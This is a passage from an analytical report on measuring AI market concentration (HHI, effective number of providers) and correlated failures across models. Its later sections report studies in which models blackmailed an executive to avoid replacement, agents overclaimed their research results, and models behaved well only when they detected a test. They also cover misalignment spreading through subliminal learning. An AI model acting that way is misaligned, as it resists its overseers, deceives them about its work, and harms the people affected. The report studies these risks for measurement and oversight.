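| HHI | Every percentage squared, then added together | How likely are two random units to have the same supplier? | 4,067 to 4,092 |
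| Effective number | 10,000 ÷ HHI | How many equal suppliers would give the same HHI? | Just under 2.5 |

The HHI can be read as a probability, as Cen and colleagues read theirs. Dividing 4,067 by 10,000 gives a 41 percent chance that two API dollars picked at random went to the same provider. So if one dollar's worth of work went to a provider with a flawed model, we should expect about 41 percent of the other dollars to have gone there too.

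The top-three share and the largest share leave out a lot about how authority is distributed. Three providers with 32, 32 and 31 percent also have a top-three share of 95 percent, but their HHI is only about 3,000. If the largest share is 55 percent, the HHI can range from about 3,025, when the other suppliers are all tiny, to 5,050, when there is only one other.

### Spending shares from Menlo

Menlo names three providers whose shares add up to less than 100%, so the calculation has to account for the other providers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures every layer of the AI industry with the HHI and keeps unlisted suppliers in the total without squaring their combined share. This treats them as many tiny firms and gives the lowest possible index, while treating them as a single firm gives the highest.

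2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, and adding 12² gives 2,914

2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067, and adding 5² gives 4,092

The effective number therefore fell from about 3.5 in 2025 to about 2.5 in 2026. Enterprise spending was at first as concentrated as if three or four equal providers had shared it, and a year later the equivalent was closer to two or three.

The 2026 range is only 25 points wide, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Menlo rounds its shares to whole percentages, so Anthropic's 55% could be anything from 54.5% to 55.5%. Allowing for rounding in all three shares widens the range to between about 3,970 and 4,180, so it's better to report 4,100.

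### Token shares from OpenRouter

The same calculation is harder for tokens because the public rankings leave out a large share of them. In the November 2026 ranking reported by Yicai Global, DeepSeek's top two models had 38 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, and unlisted models had another 38 percent. If those unlisted tokens were spread over many small developers, the index by developer would be about 1,500. If they all went to other DeepSeek models, it would be close to 6,000.

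Anyone with an OpenRouter account can narrow this range with the platform's data service, which returns the top 50 models for each day. They would add up the usage of each developer's models, divide each sum by the platform's total and square the results.

The most complete calculation so far is a few months older. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, worked from OpenRouter's own records of each user's activity, so they had no unlisted remainder to guess at. For the week of 13 April 2026 they found an HHI of 1,117 by tokens, equivalent to nine equal developers. They also calculated the index by requests and by dollars:

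| Data | Weight | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, 2025 | API spending | 2,770 to 2,914 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| Menlo, September 2026 | API spending | 4,067 to 4,092 | 2.4 to 2.5 |
| OpenRouter, April 2026 | Tokens | 1,117 | 9.0 |
| OpenRouter, April 2026 | Requests | 1,565 | 6.4 |
| OpenRouter, April 2026 | Dollars | 3,436 | 2.9 |

Most of the gap between 4,100 and 1,117 seems to come from the choice to weight by tokens or dollars, rather than from the difference between large enterprises and the developers who use gateways. The dollar and token figures come from the same gateway in the same week, and switching from tokens to dollars closes more than three-quarters of the gap with Menlo's figure.

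The weight can also change which part of the AI industry looks most concentrated. Akimitsu calculates an index of 1,149 for models from OpenRouter usage shares in July 2026, compared with 1,410 for cloud computing and 4,174 for the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. He concludes that the public debate focuses on the least concentrated layer. That conclusion wouldn't hold with Menlo's spending shares, which would give models about the same score as memory and nearly three times the score of cloud computing. His finding that some inputs are extremely concentrated holds either way, since one company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

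### The index doesn't show who leads

If Anthropic and OpenAI swapped market shares, the HHI would stay the same. This matters when sources disagree about which company leads, as the Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz surveys did.

OpenAI's 56 percent in the Andreessen Horowitz survey contributes 3,136 points to the index, and Anthropic's 55 percent in Menlo's 2026 survey contributes 3,025. The first survey's total index could be anywhere from 3,136 to 5,072, depending on how OpenAI's rivals divided the rest of the market, and that range includes Menlo's 4,100. Two analysts could therefore agree that the market has about two and a half effective suppliers but disagree about whether a regulator should examine Claude or GPT first.

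OpenRouter's rankings also gave similar index values even though the leader changed. An undated ranking from 2025 put xAI first with 28.6 percent of tokens, which gives an index between about 1,560 and 1,600. The ranking for the week of 19 October 2026 put DeepSeek first with 26.5 percent of requests, and the index was between 1,627 and 1,641. The two values are not strictly comparable, because one is based on tokens and the other on requests. A reader who saw only the index values could not tell that the unit or the leader had changed.

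A report should name the model or provider with the largest share alongside the index. A bank that wants a backup, or a regulator deciding which model to test, needs to know which one that is more than it needs the index value.

### Why a total can hide a monopoly in every sector

Suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size, banks and hospitals. Every bank's agents run on model A and every hospital's agents run on model B. Each model has half of the economy, so the index is

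50² + 50² = 5,000

If an economy had ten equal sectors, each running entirely on a different model, every model would have a 10% share of the economy, and the economy-wide index would be only 10 × 10² = 1,000. Within each sector, one model would have a 100% share, so the index would be 100² = 10,000.

The total can mislead in only one direction. It can never be higher than the average of the sector indices, weighted by the sectors' sizes. The difference between the two is

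the sum over sectors of: sector's size × the sum over models of (model's share in the sector − its share in the economy)²

where a sector's size is its fraction of the economy. In the two-sector example, each model's share in a sector is 50 points away from its share in the economy, so each sector contributes ½ × (50² + 50²) = 2,500 and the difference is 5,000. If every sector used the same mix of models, the difference would be zero.

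Now suppose that banks and hospitals each split their agents evenly between A and B. The index is still 5,000 for the whole economy, and it is now 5,000 within each sector too. A flaw in B would affect as many agents as before, but half of the hospitals would be unaffected and could take patients from the others. In the first economy, the flaw would affect every hospital at once. The economy-wide index is the same in both cases, so it has to be reported with sector figures.

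This happens in practice. In Menlo's 2025 survey, Anthropic had 54 percent of the coding market and OpenAI 21 percent, which gives coding an index of at least 3,357. The index for all API spending that year was no more than 2,914. The gap was wider on Vercel's gateway in April 2026, where Anthropic had 71 percent of back-office agents' tokens, which puts the index for that work above 5,000. Google had the largest share of the gateway as a whole, at 38 percent, so the overall index can't exceed 3,464.

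Concentration also varies across kinds of work on OpenRouter. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, compares the HHI across categories of use in 2025 and reports that a few commercial providers dominate some of them, including programming, translation, and legal and health-related tasks. Outside AI, too, the result can depend on how the market is divided. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell locally.

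A sector-wide index can also hide concentration, because each firm or product in the sector may depend on one model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that more firms were using several models but that most still concentrated their use on one. OpenRouter as a whole had nine effective developers, but according to Borri and colleagues, only 35.8 percent of its applications used two or more models in April 2026, and the median application sent all its tokens to one model.

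How many levels to report depends on who could step in after a failure. The sector figure matters most if another hospital can take the patients. If patients can't easily move, as in a town with one hospital, that hospital's own figure matters instead.

### What the merger thresholds mean

To judge whether an index of 4,100 is high, most people turn to US competition agencies' merger guidelines, which treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

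That line has moved twice. The Department of Justice set it at 1,800 in 1982, with a moderate band from 1,000 to 1,800. In 2010 the agencies raised it to 2,500, and in December 2023 they moved it back. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the line helps to decide when the agencies presume a merger illegal. The merged market must score above 1,800, and the merger must also raise the index by more than 100 points. When two companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the increase is

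(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

so a merger of companies with 8 and 7 percent would add 112 points.

The 1,800 threshold still applies. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) reports that Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump appointed to chair the Federal Trade Commission, kept the 2023 guidelines, partly for the sake of stability. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of concentration on blockchains, still treated them as current in September 2026. It compared its results with both the 2010 and the 2023 thresholds, and two of its figures fell into different categories depending on which thresholds were used.

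Some work on AI still uses the old threshold for high concentration. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and describes the market as now "moderately concentrated". The fall may be real, but under the current guidelines a market at 2,086 is still highly concentrated.

Small choices can also decide whether a market counts as highly concentrated. For the week of 2 November 2026, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* gives DeepSeek 31.8 percent of requests, OpenAI 19.3 percent and Google 13.6 percent. With the smaller developers included, the index is between 1,706 and 1,728, just below the threshold for high concentration. But 2.5 percent of requests went to models listed as "Stealth", whose developers hadn't identified themselves. If DeepSeek had made all of those models, the index would rise by 2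 × 31.8 × 2.5 = 159 points, and the market would count as highly concentrated.

The agencies drew the line to catch mergers that would let companies raise prices or coordinate with rivals, so it isn't much of a guide to safety. Even for that purpose, the evidence is disputed. Wohlleben's simulations suggest that rules based only on the *change* in the index may detect some price effects better than the 2023 guidelines do. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone isn't a reliable measure of market power, since efficient companies can also win large shares.

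A threshold for misalignment risk would need a different justification from the one for mergers. Five equal providers score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so the merger threshold falls between them. But a flaw in one provider's models would affect 20 percent of agents with five providers and 17 percent with six, and there is no obvious reason to call one dangerous and the other safe. The harm would depend far more on what those agents are allowed to do, how likely the flaw is and how soon someone notices it. The index also assumes that different providers' models fail independently. If two providers' models share a weakness, their shares should count as one, and the formula for mergers gives the resulting increase in the index.

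Competition agencies can compare mergers with later prices, but no similar record links an HHI to losses from AI agents, so any safety threshold today would be a guess. Until such a record exists, it makes more sense to compare an index with its past values or with those of other sectors measured the same way. A report can mention the 1,800 HHI threshold for readers who expect it, but should include a note that the threshold concerns pricing power.

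### How much of a change is real

Menlo's index rose by between 1,153 and 1,322 points in a year. Part of that rise could be sampling error. If *n* respondents each count equally and each names one provider, the approximate 95 percent margin of error on the HHI is

10,000 × 1.96 × (2 ÷ √*n*) × √(Σ*p*³ − (Σ*p*²)²)

where each *p* is a provider's share as a fraction and Σ means the sum over all providers. With 495 respondents in 2025 and about 400 in 2026, the margins are about 220 and 350 points. The margin for the change between the two years is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 410 points. The rise is nearly three times as large even at the lower end of its range.

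But a spending survey gives more weight to respondents who spend more. The effective number of respondents comes from the same formula as the effective number of suppliers, with each respondent's share of spending in place of market share. If four of 400 respondents each account for 20 percent of the spending and the rest share the remaining 20 percent, the survey has only about six effective respondents. Menlo hasn't published the weights needed for this calculation. If its effective sample were a tenth of the nominal one in both years, the margin of error would be about 1,300 points and the whole rise could be noise. This is a serious concern because spending on Ramp is that uneven, although Anthropic's reported revenue makes it unlikely that its growth was only a sampling error.

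A change in definitions can also look like a trend. Correcting Menlo's 2025 shares for their mixture of usage and spending, as in the section on surveys, raises the 2025 index to about 3,160. The rise to 2026 would then be about 900 points, so roughly 30 percent of the apparent increase came from the change in definition.

OpenRouter's market-share chart was based on tokens in 2025 and is now based on requests. In the April data from Borri and colleagues, the concentration index was 448 points higher when calculated from requests than from tokens, so joining the old and new charts could show a large increase that never happened.

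Gateway logs don't have sampling error in the usual sense, because the gateway counts its own traffic rather than surveying a sample of customers. The public rankings still leave out requests that users or apps keep private. A bigger difficulty is that customers switch models quickly. Around the start of September 2026, a preview version of Tencent's Hy4 was the most-used model on OpenRouter. By about mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first there, and by late October DeepSeek held the top two places.

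Developers' rankings are more stable than those of individual models. Borri and colleagues found that 35 percent of the top ten models by tokens were still in the top ten after 12 weeks, compared with 85 percent of the top ten developers. An index by model version will therefore fluctuate with every release, even when customers are just moving to the same developer's next version. The index by developer is a better guide to trends.

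Whether concentration is rising or falling can depend on how the index is weighted, even when the trend is reliable. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the index by developer on OpenRouter fell by 26 percent when Borri and colleagues weighted it by tokens and rose by 72 percent when they weighted it by dollars.

A sensible rule is to treat a change as a signal only if it passes four tests:

1. The unit, the weight and the definitions are the same at both dates, or the analyst has corrected for the differences.
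2. The ranges don't overlap after allowing for rounding and unlisted suppliers.
3. The change is larger than the margin of error. For gateway data, it should be at least twice as large as a typical change over the same length of time.
4. The change lasts for at least three months, or a second source with different customers shows it too.

OpenRouter's index by requests rose by about 80 points between the weeks of 19 October and 2 November 2026. The ranges for the two weeks don't overlap, but Z.ai's requests fell by 38 percent in a single week, so an 80-point change is probably routine. The index by tokens had a larger and more interesting rise, from 1,117 in April to at least 1,500 by late November, however the unlisted tokens were divided. By then, DeepSeek's two leading models had held the top places for five weeks in a row, which is too long for a weekend promotion to explain but doesn't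 yet pass the fourth test.

The rise in Menlo's figures passes the first two tests after the correction for definitions. Whether it passes the third depends on the unpublished weights. The increase in OpenRouter's dollar-based index is some independent evidence for the rise, although most of that increase could have happened before Menlo's 2025 survey.

### A template for reporting a result

The right-hand column fills in the template with Menlo's 2026 shares.

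| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Provider. No breakdown by model family or host |
| Weight | Spending on model APIs, which doesn't measure authority |
| Population and date | Nearly 400 US enterprise decision-makers, September 2026 |
| Largest share | Anthropic, 55% |
| Top-three share | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 95% |
| HHI | About 4,100 (3,970 to 4,180 with rounding and the unlisted 5%) |
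| Effective number | 2.4 to 2.5 |
| Result with a second weight | Tokens on OpenRouter, November 2026: at least 1,500, led by DeepSeek |
| Sector figures | Not available for 2026. Coding in 2025: at least 3,357 |
| Sampling error | About ±350 if all respondents count equally, and probably more |
| Change since the last result | Up about 900 after correcting the 2025 definition, or about 1,300 without the correction |
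| Adjustment for similar models | None. Treats each provider's models as failing independently |
| Threshold | Above the US merger line of 1,800, which concerns pricing power. No safety threshold exists |
| Publisher's interest | Menlo has invested in Anthropic |

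## Testing whether different models fail in the same way

A low HHI offers little protection against widespread failure if the providers' models fail in the same way. Suppose four providers each run a quarter of a country's hospital booking agents, so the effective number of providers is four, but all four models misread the same kind of referral letter. Every hospital then sends patients with that kind of letter to the wrong clinic.

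The hospitals may not notice, either. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on monoculture among agents, warns that a shared failure can look like agreement. Several models check the work and all reach the same wrong conclusion, so no disagreement alerts anyone to the error. The best way to find out in advance how often this happens is to give the models the same tasks and compare their mistakes.

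### Setting up the test

A test for a bank's refund agents might go like this:

1. Collect a few hundred past requests whose correct outcome the bank knows.
2. Give them to every model with the same instructions and tools. Run each model several times, since its answers vary.
3. Record how each model failed as well as whether it did. Paying a fraudulent claim and refusing a valid one are different failures with different costs.
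4. Count the requests on which each pair of models failed together.
5. Compare that count with the number to expect if the models' failures were unrelated.

Suppose models A and B each fail on 30 of 100 requests. If their failures are unrelated, B should fail on 30 percent of the requests that A gets wrong, so we would expect 9 joint failures. If there are actually 20, the correlation between their failures is

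(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.30) ÷ (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.52

on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same requests. This version of the formula works only when both models have the same failure rate. When the rates differ, the highest possible correlation is below 1, and Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, found that this can reverse the apparent order of two pairs. A measurer should therefore publish each model's failure rate next to the correlations.

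### Similar mistakes on multiple-choice tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It compares the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly using answers that two public leaderboards had collected.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
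| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance baseline assumes that when models get a question wrong, they pick at random among the wrong answers. Helm's questions have three wrong answers each, so two models that both get a question wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time. Most of Hugging Face's questions have nine wrong answers, which lowers that rate to a ninth.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation above average in accuracy than if both were average. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. But on Hugging Face, high accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two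 rival companies may therefore get less protection against shared errors than they expect.

In one unusual case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A result like that is a good reason to ask both vendors what their models were derived from.

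Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that counts all agreement, right or wrong, and subtracts what accuracy alone would produce. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and would pick the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or 1.3 percent, for an expected agreement of 65.3 percent. If they give the same answer on 80 percent of the questions, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that both split their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if their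 final choices differ.

Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, similarity between models from different developers, as measured by CAPA, rose with the models' accuracy. They also had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key, and the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51 percent against 41). The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84 across the graders, and fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after an adjustment for accuracy.

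Kim and colleagues found that graders show this kind of favouritism because they accept a wrong answer if they would have given the same one themselves. So a bank that has one model approve another model's refunds should choose the checker partly for how much its mistakes differ from the other model's.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots

A possible weakness of both studies is that some questions are harder than others, so models will tend to fail together on the hard ones even if they have nothing else in common.

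Imagine 100 refund requests, half of them easy and half hard. Two models each fail on 10 percent of the easy requests and 50 percent of the hard ones, and within each group their failures are unrelated.

| | 50 easy requests | 50 hard requests | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's failures | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Joint failures | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13 |

Each model fails on 30 percent of the requests, and the models fail together on 13 requests. A baseline that allows for difficulty predicts exactly 13 joint failures, so the count is not evidence of a shared weakness. The simple baseline predicts only 9 because it does not account for difficulty, and comparing against it would make the models appear to share a weakness.

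Goel and colleagues checked for this. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why better models make more similar mistakes. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) went further and rebuilt the baseline using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so their paper is partly self-criticism. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement on Helm vanished, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

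This adjustment isn't conclusive, because it uses the models' own failures to identify which questions are hard. Suppose bank clerks find the 50 "hard" requests simple, and the models fail on them only because they all learned the same outdated refund policy. The results would look the same as if the requests really were hard, so the adjustment would hide the flaw the bank wanted to find.

When Jo and colleagues fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed to have almost no excess agreement, although they probably share much of their design and training. The excess reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a complicated enough baseline can completely explain any pattern of joint failures. They advise deciding beforehand what the baseline may explain away, trying several reasonable baselines and testing a varied set of models. On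 Hugging Face, which has far more varied models than Helm, they still found clusters that matched who had built the models better than what the models were good at, and they concluded that some of the monoculture there is real.

The choice of baseline matters less for measuring exposure than for deciding what to do about it. A bank with 13 joint failures loses the same money whether the cause is difficulty or a shared habit. But if the requests are hard for everyone, another model won't help, and the bank should probably stop delegating them. If the models share a bad habit, a person or a model with different training could catch the errors. The bank can cheaply check which is the case by giving the jointly failed requests to a few experienced clerks.

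The same problem affects research on hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been wrong for the job, so shared error may not explain the whole gap. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that it was rare for every model to reject the same person. They did find real similarity between models, and they place the evidence between monoculture and multiplicity.

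Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline than Kim and colleagues' earlier study. They gave 38 models ten sets of questions, five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. The pairs still made the same mistakes more often than this baseline predicted. However, the baseline appears to use each model's overall error rate, so it corrects for tempting wrong answers but not fully for hard questions.

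Their method can also help find dissimilar models without an answer key. They collected each model's replies to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, as in a zip file. If two texts take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns. After a correction for how often each character appears, the pairs of models whose replies shared the fewest patterns had about half as much excess failure as those that shared the most (0.09 against 0.17, on a scale where 1 is the maximum). Comparing the meaning of the replies didn't separate the pairs in this way. The relationship is too weak to replace a proper test, but it could help a firm choose which models to test first.

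### Open-ended work and agents

Agents seldom choose from a list of answers, which seems to make joint failure more common. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. There was no question that every model got wrong when the options were included, but there were 10 when Chen removed them. In a large group, at least one model is likely to guess a multiple-choice answer correctly, but guessing rarely works when a model has to write the answer itself. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide failures that would affect every agent on the market.

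In Chen's tests, using models from different companies made errors only slightly less correlated. On a mix of fairly easy tests, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Bhardwaj and colleagues got a similar result with agents, using 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the association between their failures, but whether that model came from a different vendor made no significant difference. Some of the joint failures may have come from the first agent handing over bad work, though that alone wouldn't explain why changing the model helped. A firm that wants protection from shared flaws should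 therefore test specific models instead of relying on the number of vendors.

Similarity also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, with Claude and Gemini at 0.74. Forecasters' errors always overlap somewhat, since a surprising event surprises nearly everyone, but the correlation between people's errors is usually only 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 other tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. A bank that found Claude and Gemini to be a good combination for one job couldn't assume they would be for another.

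Comparing the steps that agents take isn't enough either. *Taxi* (2026) studied agents that investigate possible security flaws in software. Two different models working on the same suspected flaw behaved twice as similarly as one model working on two different flaws. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, then reached opposite conclusions about whether the flaw was real. Comparing their tool calls would have missed this disagreement, which was the only thing that mattered.

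### Correcting the effective number for similarity

To correct the effective number for similarity, write the shares as fractions and calculate:

effective number = 1 ÷ the sum over all pairs of (share × share × similarity)

The sum includes each model paired with itself, at a similarity of 1, and counts every pair of different models twice. If different models have a similarity of 0, only the squared shares remain and the result is the ordinary effective number. If every similarity is 1, the result is 1, because the models count as one model.

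The correlation between models' failures is a natural measure of their similarity. If every model has the same chance of failing, the variance of the total share of work that fails is proportional to this sum. The corrected number is then the number of equal and unrelated models that would make the total vary by the same amount. For this purpose, the measurer should not adjust the correlation for task difficulty, because hard tasks that every model fails also cause joint losses.

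Applied to the shares from Menlo's 2026 survey, with the unlisted 5 percent as one provider, the calculation is

1 ÷ (0.4092 + 0.5908 × similarity)

where 0.4092 is the sum of the squared shares and the same similarity applies to every pair of different providers. The table compares the result with markets of equal providers.

| Similarity | Shares of 55, 31, 9 and 5% | Four equal providers | 100 equal providers |
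|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The similarity values are illustrative, not measurements of these providers' models. Rescaling the 60 percent agreement on Helm so that chance counts as 0 gives exactly 0.4, but that figure would be the wrong one to use here. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often they fail together.

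At a similarity of 0.4, a market with 100 equal providers is equivalent to only 2.5 unrelated ones. Adding more providers could not raise that above 2.5, because the limit is always 1 divided by the similarity. Beyond the first few providers, a regulator would gain much more from making models fail in different ways than from adding models that fail in the same way.

In practice, similarity will vary between pairs of providers, and the pair with the largest shares will affect the effective number most. Suppose every pair has a similarity of 0.4 except one, which has 0.9. The effective number falls from 1.5 to 1.2 if that pair is the two largest providers, but barely changes if it is the two smallest. Someone who can test only one pair thoroughly should therefore test the two largest.

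The formula assumes that all the agents on one model fail together, which is close to true but not exact. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, two agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.92, and Gorecki and Hardt found that rewording the prompt produces some variety even within one model. Reasoning may make a model's errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared otherwise identical models with a reasoning mode switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

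### Why testing pairs is not enough

Even perfect data on every pair can't show how often *all* the models fail together. Suppose three models each do four tasks and each fails on two of them:

| | Model A fails on | Model B fails on | Model C fails on | All three fail on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| Case 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None |

In both cases, every pair of models fails together on exactly one task, which is what chance would predict, so the correlations are all zero and the corrected effective number is three. But case 1 has a task that no model can do, while in case 2 every task has at least one model that gets it right.

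In Chen's test of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Statistical models that used only the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1 to 2.3 percent, and the gap grew as Chen added models. Seventeen is a small number, and a wrong answer key or a faulty grading program would look just like a universal failure, so someone should check such cases by hand. Whoever runs the test should publish the share of tasks on which all the leading models failed, next to the results for pairs.

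### From shared errors to shared misalignment

There is much less evidence on whether models misbehave in the same situations than on whether they make the same mistakes. These are separate questions, because an agent can misread an invoice by accident, and even a very accurate agent can falsify one.

Models that make the same factual errors may also misbehave in the same ways. Developers' training data and methods overlap, so a training task that rewards faking success could teach several companies' models to fake it. But each developer also writes its own rules of conduct and trains its models to follow them, so two rivals' models could share many factual errors and still behave differently when a task rewards cheating.

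In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, an agent with access to company email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Some other models did this much less often.

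These results show that models from more than one developer engaged in this kind of misconduct, but not that their misconduct is correlated. If one model blackmails in 96 percent of runs and another in 80 percent, both will do it about 77 percent of the time even if their behavior is independent. The scenario also resembles a hard question that nearly every model gets wrong, because Anthropic deliberately left the agent almost no other way to avoid replacement. These models are also several generations old.

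More recent evidence comes from ordinary research tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 attempts by eight models from seven companies and found that the agents claimed more than their results supported in 78 percent of them. For the total to be that high, at least five of the eight models must have overclaimed on more than half of their tasks. This similarity is more worrying than blackmail in a contrived scenario for anyone who relies on agents to report their own work. It is hard to tell how much of the overclaiming is misalignment, because an agent that misunderstands its results will also overclaim.

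*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested models for 37 kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that a model that does badly on one often does badly on others. The paper suggests that this may be because of a single underlying trait, or because developers use similar training against all of these behaviours. Either way, a poor result on a few tests is a warning about untested behaviour. The finding doesn't show that two rival models would misbehave in the same situations.

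The case for shared misalignment is stronger when models have a common base. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. As described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats, and the student sometimes became fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could spread in the same way, but that traits generally didn't pass between models with different bases.

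If this happens in commercial training, a developer that trains a new model on an older one's output could pass on a hidden flaw even after removing every visible trace of it. The flaw would probably stay within the family, which supports counting by model family when the concern is misalignment. But the effect may be narrower than it first seemed, because the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, the result is more relevant to firms that customise an existing model than to developers that train one in full.

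Researchers could test this directly by giving the leading models several hundred situations that vary in how strongly they tempt an agent to misbehave. They would calculate the correlation in misconduct for each pair of models, then check whether the pairs with the most similar errors also had the most similar misconduct. None of the studies above made that comparison. Until someone does, anyone measuring concentration out of concern about misalignment should calculate the effective number using several values for the similarity between models, rather than just one.

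## How one misaligned model becomes an economy-wide loss

The bank, the hospital and the software firm from the first section have no dealings with one another, yet a single misaligned model could damage all three in the same week. The total damage depends on what training did to the model, how much authority firms gave its copies, what triggers the bad behaviour, and how long it takes someone to notice that the cases are connected.

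### From one training process to many losses

Every copy of a model runs on the same trained parameters. A company that hires 10,000 clerks will probably hire some dishonest ones, but finding one is little evidence that any other clerk is dishonest. Running 10,000 copies of a model is like hiring the same clerk 10,000 times. If training has left the model disposed to bypass any check that blocks a task, every copy has that disposition, including copies that haven't met such a check yet.

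The developer can easily miss a disposition like this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that testing before release can't reveal every way a model might fail. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass.

Firms then give the copies authority. Suppose fifty banks run refund agents on the model, and each bank's agents can pay out up to $1 million a day. The bad behaviour appears at 40 percent of the banks, and it takes three days for someone to stop it. The most they can lose is

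50 banks × $1 million a day × 0.4 × 3 days = $60 million

although no single bank loses more than $3 million. A concentration index helps only with the first part of this calculation, which is how much authority one model holds.

The behaviour also needs a trigger that reaches many places at about the same time, such as an update, the end of a financial year or a news story that every agent reads. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared trigger of this kind in a simulated financial market, where agents on one model traded alongside random traders. When the news was neutral, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value than they did with random traders alone.

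In other runs, every agent read commentary that said the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and instructed them to trade on the lower value. Pricing errors grew with the number of agents, until the average error was five to seven times the baseline. These agents were gullible rather than misaligned. Still, agents that made the market more accurate in ordinary conditions all mispriced the asset together when one input changed.

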